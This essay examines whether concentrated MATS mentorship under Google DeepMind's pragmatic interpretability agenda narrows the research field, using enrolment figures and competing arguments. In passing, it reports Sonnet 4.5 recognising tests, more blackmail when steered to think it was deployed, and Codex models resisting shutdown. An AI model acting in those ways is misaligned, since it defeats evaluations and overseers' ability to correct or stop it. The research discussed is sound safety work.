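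David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University, worries about a different loss. The organisers of an interpretability workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asked him to respond to Nanda's post. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) recalls that glassmakers on Murano had learned to grind lenses for spectacles, an immensely useful trade. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no obvious practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter.

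Bau sees a similar opportunity in AI, which gives people a second example of intelligence, and one they can take apart. He wants researchers to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use. But he thinks the most important interpretability work helps people understand more themselves, for example by teaching them things that only AI systems had discovered. He expects the pragmatic turn to bring more research on detecting deception, which he thinks matters less.

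A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was hardly idle, since he had long been wrestling with whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The change puts his position closer to Google DeepMind's than his title suggests, because its team also lets people follow their curiosity in a well-chosen setting. Galileo is also a poor example of slow research, because he was sketching the moon within months of hearing about the telescope. His story supports asking questions that nobody is paying for, which newcomers in a pragmatic stream could easily stop doing, but it offers little evidence about ten-year projects.

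A third worry is that pragmatic projects will gradually stop being interpretability research. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh distinguishes two goals, learning how a model works and improving a chosen measure of safety. Pragmatic researchers hope to do both. But methods that use a model's internals take extra effort, and they have to compete with methods that don't. The projects that survive are the ones that win that competition, whether or not anyone learned much from them, and eventually people recognise only improvement on the safety measure as progress.

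In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which train a language model to turn activations into readable text. Anthropic warned that the text may describe things the activations don't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced it. Yogesh thinks such a method could fail both at explaining models, since it doesn't reveal the mechanism, and at monitoring them, since it may mislead its users. Activation oracles, which Nanda's fellows worked on in the summer of 2026, raise a similar concern.

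Those fellows are also some evidence against the trap, since they wrote up their research even though their oracles never beat a simple probe on one set of tasks. Google DeepMind adds that a proxy task can test understanding directly. A researcher who thinks she knows why a model is deceptive can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the deception. If she is right, she scores on both of Yogesh's boards at once. Yogesh's case is stronger when an insight makes no testable difference yet. Google DeepMind wants to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks, so such an insight would count for little.

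### The interests of the lab

A mentor who works for a frontier lab might also steer mentees toward what the lab needs. Academic supervisors have interests too, but their students' projects aren't expected to help sell a product. Google DeepMind's team addressed in its post whether it had changed course to prove itself useful to Google. It said that it has a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact and believes the new direction is the best way to do so. It also pointed out that Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, all outside the AGI companies, had argued for broadly the same approach.

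Outsiders can't check how much autonomy the team has. The support from people outside Google is better evidence, because they had no need to please the company and, by the team's account, several of them made these points first. Their support doesn't prove that the approach is right, but it makes fairly implausible the crude version of the worry, which is that Google wanted useful tools and its researchers found a philosophy to match.

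The field can also narrow more subtly, without pressure from management. People at a lab work every day with its newest models and private data, so they can come to see the problems these make accessible as the important ones. The team says it largely left such advantages out of its advice, and that simple methods suit outsiders well because they need less computing. But one of its examples is a search for strange behaviour in the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro, which few people outside Google could attempt.

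The advice on curiosity shows how this could affect newcomers. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic often explores for weeks without a clear task. Google DeepMind considers the team unusually successful and credits its excellent research taste and its early access to new models, where there is plenty left to find. Google DeepMind thinks these advantages justify looser limits on exploration, and it doesn't expect many readers to share them. The advice to limit exploration is sensible for one fellow, who could otherwise waste her whole summer. If every fellow follows it, though, open-ended exploration will mostly happen inside the labs.

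Many fellows hope to work at frontier AI labs. An interviewer at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, told Nanda that about seven of the roughly 50 people he had mentored by then were doing important work at frontier AI companies. Fellows who want these jobs have reason to learn what labs want, even if their mentors never mention it.

### The argument step by step

Put together, and with the missing steps filled in, the case runs as follows:

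1. A few mentors at frontier labs teach a large share of the people entering interpretability, and the mentors who teach the rest don't offer enough variety to make up for it.
2. Newcomers take on their mentors' priorities and keep them after the fellowship ends.
3. The mentors cause this. Under other supervisors, the same people would have read the same results and chosen a wider range of work.
4. The work that newcomers pass over, such as long projects, studies of toy models and questions without an early payoff, is worth more than the extra pragmatic work they do instead.
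5. A field that tries fewer approaches makes slower progress, because it is more likely to miss the one that works.
6. Therefore, when a leading lab changes direction, its mentors narrow the field and leave it worse off.

Together, the claims about reach, lasting influence and cause would establish that concentrated mentorship narrows the field. MATS itself has worried about steering the field, so the concern isn't limited to critics. These claims wouldn't establish that narrowing does harm. Gao and Bau mostly argue that the neglected work is valuable. Someone with Hendrycks's concerns could reject that and still object to concentration, on the grounds that a field that follows a few people shares all their mistakes. Formal models of how scientists divide their work suggest that whether concentration does harm depends on the circumstances.

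The claim that mentorship causes this narrowing is the hardest to establish, since Nanda and his fellows read the same papers and see the same methods fail. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which Nanda did not supervise, was already doing pragmatic safety work when Google DeepMind announced its own change, so researchers can evidently move in this direction without being his students.

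## The case that the new direction corrects an imbalance

Google DeepMind's interpretability team openly wants other researchers to change what they work on, and argues that the field already leans too far towards curiosity-driven basic science. In an appendix replying to objections, the team wrote that it expects such science to attract more people than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. If so, a mentor who steers newcomers towards practical problems makes the field more varied, at least for a while.

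### An argument about the next researcher

The team's claim is only about what the marginal researcher should work on. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of a field's 100 researchers do basic science and ten work on practical safety problems. The ten have plenty of easy problems that nobody has tried to solve. The 101st researcher would probably achieve more by joining them, even if basic science matters more overall. This argument stops applying once enough people have moved. The team seems to accept that, since it looks forward to a time when it no longer considers the pragmatic approach neglected.

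The team is less sure that ambitious interpretability in particular is overcrowded, and it wants to keep that work as one bet among several. It called doubt about the overcrowding a fair objection and found it "pretty hard to tell". Its impression was that most people in the field prefer curiosity-driven basic science to pragmatic work. But complete reverse-engineering is a narrower activity. Although people often discussed it and the team itself once attempted it, the team couldn't say how many others were really doing it.

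Moving someone out of a popular kind of basic science could well add variety to the field's research, but moving one of the handful of people who are trying to understand a whole network would reduce it. A newcomer who follows the advice can't easily tell which effect her choice will have.

### Why the team changed course

The team's reasons would apply even without mentoring. One is that models have become much more interesting to study. Before 2025, researchers had theorised for years about models that behave differently when they recognise a test, but had seen little more than a model remarking that a question looked like one. Then Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests often enough to spoil Anthropic's alignment evaluations. Researchers have also become better at producing such behaviour on purpose, for example by training an open model further on documents written to instil it. A summer fellow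 can now run experiments on questions that were mostly speculation when Nanda began supervising. His earlier preference for deep answers to narrow questions may have been reasonable at the time.

Full reverse-engineering has progressed slowly. Models seem to spread concepts across layers as well as neurons. When a researcher disables one component, others may compensate. This effect, called self-repair, hides what the component was doing. SAEs still leave a significant approximation error. The team sees some progress on networks designed to be interpretable, the approach Gao's group has taken, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models.

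Reasoning models make things harder still, as Google DeepMind explained in a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* A model with about 50 layers can do roughly 100 steps of computation in sequence to produce one token, and roughly 100,000 over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. It might spend 50 sentences on a wrong approach to a maths problem, write "Wait", find a better approach and then check its answer. A researcher who traces only the final token will probably find the model copying an answer it wrote earlier. The hard part may have been noticing the mistake or thinking of the new approach, and the standard tools don't show which.

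The team suspects that networks combine some legible structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that interpretability has succeeded mostly on the legible part. It is willing to leave the rest unexplained. A partial explanation is adequate for someone who wants to know why a model did one particular thing, but it can't prove that a model is safe in every situation, and the team no longer attempts such a proof.

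The team also worries that researchers easily fool themselves. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them largely by how closely they reproduced a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much an improvement mattered, and Nanda said in a talk that he learned little in the first half of that year. The team learned faster once it tried SAEs on practical tasks.

Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that ambitious work has good feedback of its own. One of his tests replaces a model's activations with the ones a written explanation predicts, then checks whether the model still performs as well. This measures how accurate the explanation is. Google DeepMind wants to know whether the explanation lets anyone do something new, which even an accurate explanation might not do.

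The strength of the case also depends on when AGI arrives and what it looks like. The team takes seriously the chance that it arrives within two to five years and particularly values work that would be useful by then, though it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. Someone who expects AGI to differ greatly from today's language models, as Gao does, has less reason to follow the advice. The team replies that such a person should also be less excited about nearly all experimental safety work. It concedes that foundational science might look better to someone with this view, and suggests topics that have stayed relevant for years across different kinds of network, such as superposition.

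### Advice for people outside the labs

Most readers of the post don't have the team's access to unreleased models and large amounts of computing. But the skills the team wants researchers to use, such as manipulating activations and testing rival explanations of a behaviour, don't require a job at Google. New problems keep appearing, and a standard method would often solve one if somebody tried it. The team counts finding out which method works as a real contribution, so a newcomer doesn't have to invent anything. Other researchers have released models trained to keep secrets, and outsiders can practise extracting those secrets.

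Academics have made a similar case. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge its work partly by whether the findings lead anyone to act differently. They complain that reviewers accept papers just for introducing new methods and may dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering. Eleven of the twelve authors have university affiliations. The paper cites Nanda's post, so its support isn't fully independent, but it also draws on a workshop held months before the post.

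Orgad and colleagues also describe the main obstacle for outsiders. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, and companies keep those of many frontier models private. Google DeepMind had this problem when some of OpenAI's Codex models kept resisting shutdown after the clearer instruction. Its researchers could only speculate that models specialised for coding treat a shutdown script as another puzzle. Outsiders have the same problem with every closed model, including Google's. They can follow most of the advice on open models, but they can't always apply it to the behaviour that made it attractive.

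### More methods, possibly fewer goals

A mentor who accepts any method that works gives fellows more to choose from. In the companion post, Google DeepMind recommends probes that monitor a running model using little compute, AI agents that do interpretability research, and audits of odd behaviour in real models. It also wants better ways of extracting insights from large collections of text. In one example, researchers analysed Grok-4's answers to chat prompts and discovered that the model was unusually cautious. They had no access to its internals, so they ran open models on the answers and applied SAEs to those models.

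Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin combined several methods in a single MATS project, supervised by the team, to find out what reasoning training adds to a model. They compared the next-token predictions of a reasoning model with those of the original model it was trained from. The predictions mostly matched, but they differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model was about to backtrack. The original could also backtrack fairly well if someone supplied the "Wait". Venhoff and Arcuschin then built a hybrid in which the original model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Apparently the original already had some of the skills but couldn't reliably tell when to use them.

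The goals are less varied. In July 2025, before the announcement, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and wanted a portfolio of different things, all meant to increase confidence that AI systems are safe. The companion post is similarly focused on safety. Its main aims are to distinguish a scheming model from a confused one, support other safety research, prevent seriously harmful actions and influence what models learn in training.

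Bau divides his laboratory's research into three kinds. Adversarial work looks for what models conceal, empowerment work helps people understand more, and scientific work studies what thinking is. Nearly everything on Google DeepMind's list is adversarial. Its basic science of AI psychology overlaps with the scientific kind, but the list doesn't include teaching people things that only AI systems have discovered. So the field can use more varied methods while pursuing less varied goals, and a newcomer who moves from Bau's questions to Google DeepMind's would contribute to both changes.

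The team itself loses less than it seems to, since it sought general understanding only as a step towards safe AGI. It also invites readers to apply its approach to different views of what would help. It welcomes tools that ordinary users adopt, even those with no clear connection to AGI, as what it calls a diversifying bet.

Pragmatism also doesn't have to serve AGI safety. Orgad and colleagues call research actionable if it guides a decision towards any goal outside interpretability. Research that helps a radiologist decide whether to trust an AI-assisted diagnosis would qualify. The range of goals narrows when mentors combine a practical test of success with one shared view of what matters most, and the shared view probably narrows it more.

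### Two weeks at a time

One objection to the two-week limit on exploration is that it favours quick wins. A few unpredictable discoveries may account for most of the value of basic science, as the team partly conceded before Ngo raised a similar worry.

The team replies that researchers rarely know which difficult idea deserves their persistence. Someone can work on a hard problem for months and either succeed or get nowhere. The team suggests treating the limit as a date to check in. A researcher who has seen progress or still has ideas can continue, as long as she chooses to do so deliberately. She can also keep a hard problem and change her approach to it every two weeks. In his talk, Nanda said that most possible projects aren't fruitful, so researchers need something that makes them "fail fast".

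This argument is persuasive for a MATS fellow, whose twelve weeks of supervised research allow six two-week attempts. It is less persuasive for the field as a whole, because the team wants some fraction of researchers to explore freely but doesn't say which ones. An approach that shows its first promising result in the third month would fail several checks in a row, and a conscientious newcomer would probably have dropped it by then.

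### Lindsey's looser version

One MATS project under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic came close to that. Christina Lu and her collaborators began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the helpful character that a chat model plays. They explored for a month or two without a clear goal. Eventually they found that the main direction along which the model's activations varied seemed to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. This gave them their first task, which was to test whether holding the model at the Assistant end made it harder to manipulate without making it less capable. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a search for proxy tasks.

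Even the steering of Sonnet 4.5, the team's leading example of pragmatic interpretability, started this way. Somebody at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards thinking it was in real use, and they found that it blackmailed people more often. The researchers wanted an accurate measure of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so they could aim to suppress its suspicion but had to avoid aiming for a particular rate of misbehaviour. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without producing any blackmail, and the researchers had to explore further to understand why.

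A fellow of Lindsey's and a fellow of Nanda's could therefore learn quite different habits while both doing pragmatic work. The looser style depends on research taste, which beginners mostly lack, but Nanda's supervision is meant to provide it. If that works, beginners with a good mentor can safely do more open-ended exploration than the post recommends to its readers. Lu's project is an example.

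### Were most newcomers already pragmatic?

The argument that pragmatic mentoring adds variety holds only if most newcomers would otherwise have chosen something else. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the source of the earlier figure for reverse engineering, roughly estimates how many people work in each area. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry, and the categories overlap.

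| Area of interpretability | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Monitoring concepts inside models | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering, including steering | 20–100 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |

If only the area with "pragmatic" in its name counts as pragmatic work, that work has about one person for every five in reverse engineering and sparse coding combined, which fits the team's account. But the last three areas also consist largely of probes, steering and safety tasks. Including them raises the pragmatic total to between 110 and 310 people, roughly even with the 150 to 300 in reverse engineering and sparse coding.

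The broader count probably better matches how Google DeepMind uses the word "pragmatic". Arb Research lists Casademunt's work on misleading training cues under activation engineering, while Google DeepMind presents it as an exemplary pragmatic project. Some of the steering research surely lacks a North Star or a fair comparison with simpler methods, so the true figure may lie between the two counts. Some researchers had also changed course on their own. One commenter on the announcement linked to a post he had written almost a year earlier about moving from mechanistic to "prosaic" interpretability.

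Evidence from 2026 gives the team some support. Orgad and colleagues describe their successful examples of actionable research as a relatively small fraction of the literature. Of the submissions to the 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. That is a lot for a workshop on this subject, though reviewers raised no such complaint about nearly four in five. In November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the field into six orientations: pragmatic research, ambitious research, and research on how models learn, on what causes their behaviour, on models that interpret themselves and on automation. The pragmatic approach evidently hadn't displaced the others within a year, although a list of orientations doesn't show how many people follow each.

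The balance could still shift quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability across three publication venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold rise, and suggested that the annual total could reach 300 to 500 by 2027. In a field growing that fast, newcomers soon make up most of the researchers. If many of them followed the advice to do pragmatic work, such work could stop being neglected within a couple of years, and estimates as loose as Arb Research's might not reveal the change.

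None of these figures separates newcomers from established researchers. The evidence is better for Nanda's own stream, because by early 2025 he was asking applicants for useful tasks and fair comparisons. His fellows were already leaning towards pragmatic work when the team published its advice, so the advice can add more variety among people he doesn't teach than among his fellows, particularly in academic groups that still prefer basic science.

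## What share of new researchers one stream reaches, and who teaches the rest

Both sides so far assume that one mentor's advice can noticeably change what a field works on. A third view is that it can't, because newcomers have many mentors to choose from. On this view, if Google DeepMind gives up on reverse-engineering, somebody elsewhere will keep teaching it. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, comes closest to treating this as policy. In the January 2026 podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, on The Cognitive Revolution, he compared MATS to an index fund, which buys a little of everything because nobody knows what will pay off.

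This view is right only if Nanda's stream is small compared with the others and the other mentors teach something different. Enrolment figures mostly show the stream's relative size, but it is harder to judge whether the teaching differs.

### Ten fellows out of 63

The most complete figures are from the winter of 2023–24. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, counted 63 fellows. Nanda mentored ten of them, about 16%. MATS had around 20 mentors at the time, so this was roughly three times an even share.

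That comparison understates Nanda's role in training interpretability researchers because it includes fellows who came to study other subjects, such as AI governance. MATS put interpretability at 44% of fellows' research that winter, or roughly 28 people. If all ten of Nanda's fellows were among them, he supervised about 36% of that group.

The retrospective also reports that 52% of the talks at the programme's closing symposium featured interpretability of some kind, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability in particular. These are shares of talks, and a talk can feature a subject that isn't the speaker's main interest. Applying them to the 63 fellows anyway gives Nanda a share of 30% and 43% respectively, so he taught roughly three to four in ten.

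He also taught people who never became his fellows. Thirty entered his training phase that winter, and another 14 followed it knowing they could not advance. They read four well-known papers from the ambitious tradition, including one on superposition and one on SAEs, but they also discussed whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all.

When MATS asked the fellows what they would have done that winter without the programme, only 13%, or eight people, expected to do alignment research with a mentor. Another 24% expected to do it alone, and 21% expected to work at a technology company outside the field. Other programmes have grown a lot since then, but in 2024 MATS was the main place where newcomers could easily find a different mentor.

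### A smaller part of a larger programme

MATS has roughly doubled in size since then, while Nanda's stream has stayed about the same. MATS doesn't regularly publish the size of each stream or the number of interpretability fellows, so the table has gaps.

| Cohort | Fellows | Interpretability | Nanda's fellows | His share of the cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 44% of fellows' research | 10 | 16% |
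| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 35% planned | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 23% of fellows | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | – | 8 | 8% |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | – | about 8 | about 7% |

By these figures, Nanda's share of each cohort has fallen by more than half. That supports the third view, at least for AI safety as a whole.

Nanda's share of interpretability fellows is less certain, because their number in 2026 isn't public. Kidd said in January 2026 that interpretability made up about 26% of the cohort then under way, but the host had asked him about mentors, so the share of fellows may have been different. If the share of fellows was also 26%, and held until the summer, the summer cohort had about 31 interpretability fellows, and Nanda had about a quarter of them.

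The other figure comes from *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, one part of the unsigned analysis *MATS fellow selection*. It identifies eight streams besides Nanda's doing hands-on interpretability in summer 2026. Together they ranked 41 applicants they wanted. Ranked applicants got either an offer or a place on the waiting list, and across MATS there were about 120 offers and 63 waitlisted applicants, so roughly two in three got an offer. At that rate, the eight streams had about 27 fellows. Nanda's eight fellows bring the total to about 35, which makes his share 23%. If all 41 ranked applicants had joined, his share would have been 16%.

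Both methods are rough, so their close agreement may be partly luck. One of the eight streams also works on AI control, some of the 41 may have gone to streams in other subjects, and the count may miss interpretability projects in mixed streams. Still, Nanda's share of interpretability fellows has probably dropped from about a third to about a quarter or a fifth, a smaller drop than in his share of the whole cohort.

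Most of that fall disappears when fellows are counted by lab instead of by mentor. Arthur Conmy, who works under Nanda at Google DeepMind, runs one of the other streams. *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, from the same analysis, shows that he ranked eight applicants. If about five of them joined, the two Google DeepMind streams had 13 of the 35 interpretability fellows, or 37%. Conmy asks fellows to test interpretability methods on safety problems and compare them with simpler baselines, so his stream is unlikely to offset Nanda's emphasis.

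Some of Nanda's former trainees go on to work with other MATS mentors. *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* followed 23 people from his training phase who were in the general application pool for summer 2026. Thirteen of them (57%) were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 19% of all applicants who reached the final stage of the empirical track. Eight of the 13 had failed MATS's central screening. Nanda's own stream may have ranked some or most of the 13, so at most 13 can have reached other mentors. The previous summer, by Nanda's account, five people found other MATS mentors through his training. If they all joined that summer's cohort, he had trained 13 of its 98 fellows, including the eight he supervised.

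Totals over the years suggest a similar share. Nanda was estimated to have mentored about 50 people in mid-2025, and MATS's description of his stream for summer 2026 gave about 60. The estimates differ mostly because he kept taking on fellows. MATS still gave about 60 for autumn 2026, though the true number was probably somewhat higher by then. Sixty people would be about 11% of the 527 alumni MATS had counted by mid-2026.

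The estimate for the whole field is very rough. Adding up Arb Research's 2025 headcounts for six areas of interpretability gives 260 to 610 full-time equivalents, but this counts some people twice, so the true workforce is smaller. If Nanda took eight fellows in each of MATS's three cohorts a year, he would train 24 people a year, equal to 4% to 9% of that total and a larger share of the true workforce. At that rate, the fellows he trained over a few years would matter to the field even if no single cohort did.

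### MATS's attempt to keep a balance

Rocket and colleagues described MATS's aim as a "diverse portfolio of research bets", some of which could succeed even if others failed. So the value of another mentor depends on which mentors MATS already has. The organisers considered how much a research agenda would reduce the risk of catastrophe and what trusted experts thought of it. They also asked whether it might lead to a new paradigm, if the field needed one, and how supporting it would affect the field's ideas and talent.

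The people who run MATS, the largest training programme, worried that backing too many mentors with a similar style could unintentionally steer the field towards a narrower range of work. A cohort of about 60 fellows was large next to a field of about 500 technical researchers. They raised this concern about a year and a half before Google DeepMind announced its change of direction.

The organisers decided that mechanistic interpretability had taken up too much of the winter cohort. For summer 2024 they planned to cut interpretability as a whole from 44% to 35% of fellows' research and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%. (Oversight research looks for ways to supervise models that outperform their supervisors.) One mentor who looked at the new list thought that 11 of the 39 mentors did mechanistic interpretability, compared with about eight of 23 in the winter. Nanda replied that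 the number of fellows matters much more than the number of mentors, since he alone had taken ten.

By the winter of 2024–25, interpretability had fallen well below the target. *MATS mentor selection*, the program's account of how it built that cohort, assigns interpretability 18 of 77 fellows, or 23%. MATS says it "deliberately rebalanced" its research, so the fall was intentional. Kidd's figure of 26% in January 2026 suggests that the lower share lasted. Evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, were then slightly ahead at 27%.

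Of the 87 people who applied to mentor at MATS in winter 2024–25, 24 were interpretability researchers, the largest group. MATS accepted seven of them, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. The other 17 interpretability applicants didn't get to teach in that round. Some were presumably weaker candidates, and nothing public shows what they would have taught, but they might have provided some of the variety that the third view relies on.

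In winter 2024–25, MATS was shorter of places for fellows than of willing mentors, who asked for a combined 223 fellows when it expected to take 80. For the Summer 2025 cohort, 115 people applied to mentor and 57 did. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the field lacks senior people who can supervise juniors. That may well be true of organisations that need permanent managers.

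When MATS cuts interpretability, one mentor's share of it can also increase. Nanda's number of fellows in winter 2024–25 isn't public. If he took eight, as he did the following summer, he supervised 44% of the 18 interpretability fellows, up from 36% a year earlier. The cut would then have made interpretability a smaller part of AI safety and more dependent on Nanda. To reduce his share, MATS would have to limit his stream or add other interpretability mentors. Its published targets cover subjects but not individual mentors.

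### Who chooses the mentors

MATS describes its selection as a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. For winter 2024–25, MATS shortlisted about 30 possible advisers, and the 12 who were available rated prospective mentors from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more, then picked some of those between 5 and 7 to add variety, partly because it suspected that its advisers were biased.

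Nanda was one of the 12 advisers, six of whom worked on interpretability of some kind. Anyone with a conflict of interest had to declare it, and MATS disregarded the ratings people gave themselves. But advisers mostly rated people in their own areas, so Nanda probably judged some of the researchers who would have offered newcomers an alternative to his stream. Individual ratings are secret, and nothing suggests that he favoured people who agreed with him. MATS accepted 29% of the interpretability applicants, a lower rate than in any other area, even though half the advisers worked in the field.

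At first MATS published only the number of advisers in each field and kept their names private, hoping for franker ratings. A reader objected that nobody could judge the process from those numbers. MATS later listed most of the names, which is how outsiders know about Nanda's role.

Kidd says the committee now has between 20 and 40 members. On the podcast Into AI Safety, he said that MATS in its early years tried to understand how its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), decided what to support. It then formed a committee of the same experts the funder would have consulted. When the host suggested that this made funding the basis for choosing mentors, Kidd disagreed. He said that for at least two and a half years MATS had chosen mentors without consulting Coefficient Giving, and that the funder trusts its process.

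Even if the funder never interferes, this arrangement weakens the case that having many mentors provides independent opinions. Mentors with different employers may still owe their places to much the same group of experts. An agenda that those experts underrate could have trouble getting either fellows from MATS or money from Coefficient Giving. MATS's extra picks for variety reduce this problem, although MATS also decides what counts as variety.

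Before a careers fair in winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows which organisations they most wanted to see, and the 23 who answered put Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI top. When a reader who works on AI policy raised this, an organiser replied that it was natural, because many fellows worked on subjects whose leading teams were at those companies. The reader answered that MATS had selected both the mentors and the fellows, so it was partly responsible for the fellows' interests. That seems right, and it applies to interpretability as much as to careers.

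A single set of advisers hasn't obviously led mentors to choose fellows by the same standard. In summer 2026, MATS gave applicants to the empirical track a central score for research, technical and soft skills. Roger Grosse's ranking of eight applicants closely followed that score, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Conmy's ranking of eight correlated negatively with the score (−0.60), as did the ranking of six by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit (−0.52). With so few applicants ranked, any of these results could be largely chance.

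### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is the largest alternative to Google DeepMind for someone who wants a mentor at a frontier lab. Its researchers teach through MATS and a programme of their own.

MATS's Anthropic stream has 11 mentors. Three of them, Samuel Marks, Trenton Bricken and Jack Lindsey, list interpretability among their subjects, along with AI control and the study of misaligned models. Marks leads a team that wants to judge models by whether their thinking looks suspicious instead of by whether they behave well. The team's problems include detecting lies, even those that are hard to spot from the output alone. He accepts both methods that look inside the model and methods that only question it. Bricken is working on getting Claude to audit models for misalignment automatically. Lindsey studies introspection, personas and representations of emotion, and uses what he learns to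 check Anthropic's production models for deception.

Much of this would also fit in Nanda's stream. Detecting deception is in his stream's description too, and he and Marks both let fellows choose between internal and external methods. Someone who picked Anthropic over Google DeepMind would learn different habits, particularly from Lindsey, who allows longer exploration, but would be much less likely to find a different purpose.

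The summer 2026 cohort had a joint stream instead, MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*. By autumn, MATS was listing it next to the separate Anthropic stream. OpenAI researchers pitch projects to the joint stream's fellows, but all 13 mentors on its published list work at Anthropic. So a newcomer who wants to work on Leo Gao's ambitious plan at OpenAI can't pick him from that list, though someone from his group could still pitch a project.

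Anthropic's fellowship is bigger than any MATS stream. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, over three times the 60 that MATS credits to Nanda over several years. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to join Anthropic full time. During the four-month program, each fellow chooses an idea proposed by an Anthropic researcher and develops it with that researcher as mentor.

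Anthropic names mechanistic interpretability as one of the programme's six research areas but does not say how many fellows work in each. If a sixth of the fellows worked on it, that would be more than 30 people in under two years, comparable to Nanda's intake over the same period. The real number could easily be half or double that.

In one project close to the ambitious tradition, fellows helped develop and release a method for making attribution graphs, which partly show the internal steps a model took to reach an output. Other researchers can use it to trace circuits in supported open models, change the components they find, and check whether the output changes as predicted. So Anthropic was still training newcomers to do this kind of work in 2025, while Nanda's stream was moving away from it.

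This is good evidence that one lab can make up for another, though perhaps only for a while. Anthropic wants fellows to study questions that match its overall research priorities, and its interpretability team has since moved substantially towards work expected to bring benefits within 18 months. If its mentors pitch projects in line with that change, the two largest lab routes for newcomers will be moving in the same direction. On the third view, a change at one lab is an independent event that the other labs can compensate for. This view works much less well when the labs change together, whether because they influenced one another or because they reached the same conclusion from the same results.

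### Mentors with different questions

Some programmes do cover different research questions. The interpretability company Goodfire announced a three-month fellowship in San Francisco for autumn 2025, entirely about interpretability. Its projects included studying how models' internal representations change, how to analyse causes inside a network, and how to tell when a model has memorised its training data instead of learning something general.

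Another Goodfire group uses interpretability to make scientific discoveries. It cites Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, in which the company's researchers found a representation of the tree of life. Biologists already had such a tree, so the finding mainly suggests that this approach can recover real knowledge. But the group's aim is very close to Bau's hope that people will learn new things from AI systems. Google DeepMind's list of problems doesn't include that goal.

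Goodfire's programme was small, with only a few researchers in each research direction, and it preferred applicants with strong machine learning experience. A physicist or former trader without that experience would find MATS easier to enter. Goodfire also has commercial interests, and its fellows could finish with a product or a piece of infrastructure instead of a paper. Its programme shows that a mentor at a company needn't work only on AI safety, because a company with different customers has reasons to study different questions.

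MATS has other mentors whose interests differ from Nanda's. ARC seeks a systematic, theoretical way to explain a network's behaviour from its mechanisms, and asks for fellows with a strong background in mathematics. Dan Murfet and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a small group that studies how structure forms inside a network during training, also mentor fellows. So do researchers from Simplex, another small group, and Lee Sharkey, who has moved to Goodfire. Kidd described the work at Timaeus and Simplex as something of a moonshot but very promising.

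In summer 2026, ARC ranked six applicants, and Murfet and Hoogland ranked five. If two in three received offers, these two streams together had about seven fellows, nearly as many as Nanda. A newcomer who wants to do foundational work can therefore find a mentor in the same programme if she knows enough mathematics, though many of the software engineers and undergraduates who enter through Nanda's stream may not know enough.

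Kidd also has a reason to keep such mentors. When his podcast host asked whether the turn to pragmatic interpretability had left any room for people who want to understand everything about a model, Kidd thought there was plenty. His argument is that much of the AI safety field hopes AI systems will do a large part of its research, and they might compress decades of human work into a short time. Progress that people make now on slow, ambitious plans would make those plans easier to hand over. Long projects would therefore become more attractive as AI improves, whereas Google DeepMind's team prefers work that helps soon, partly because AGI might come early.

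### University groups

In a comment on the winter 2023–24 retrospective, Nanda named academic labs and Apollo Research as the main places to do mechanistic interpretability outside the big companies. University supervisors are the hardest group to count because nobody publishes a total for their students. They are probably also the most varied group, since Bau's lab alone covers adversarial, scientific and educational questions, and professors don't need approval from MATS's advisers.

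Some newcomers have both kinds of supervisor. In winter 2023–24, 28% of MATS fellows had a doctorate or were working towards one. A doctoral student who spends a summer with Nanda returns to an adviser who may want something quite different, and she has several years to change her mind. An independent researcher or a software engineer who has just left a job is less likely to have another supervisor to return to, so any narrowing effect would probably be strongest among them.

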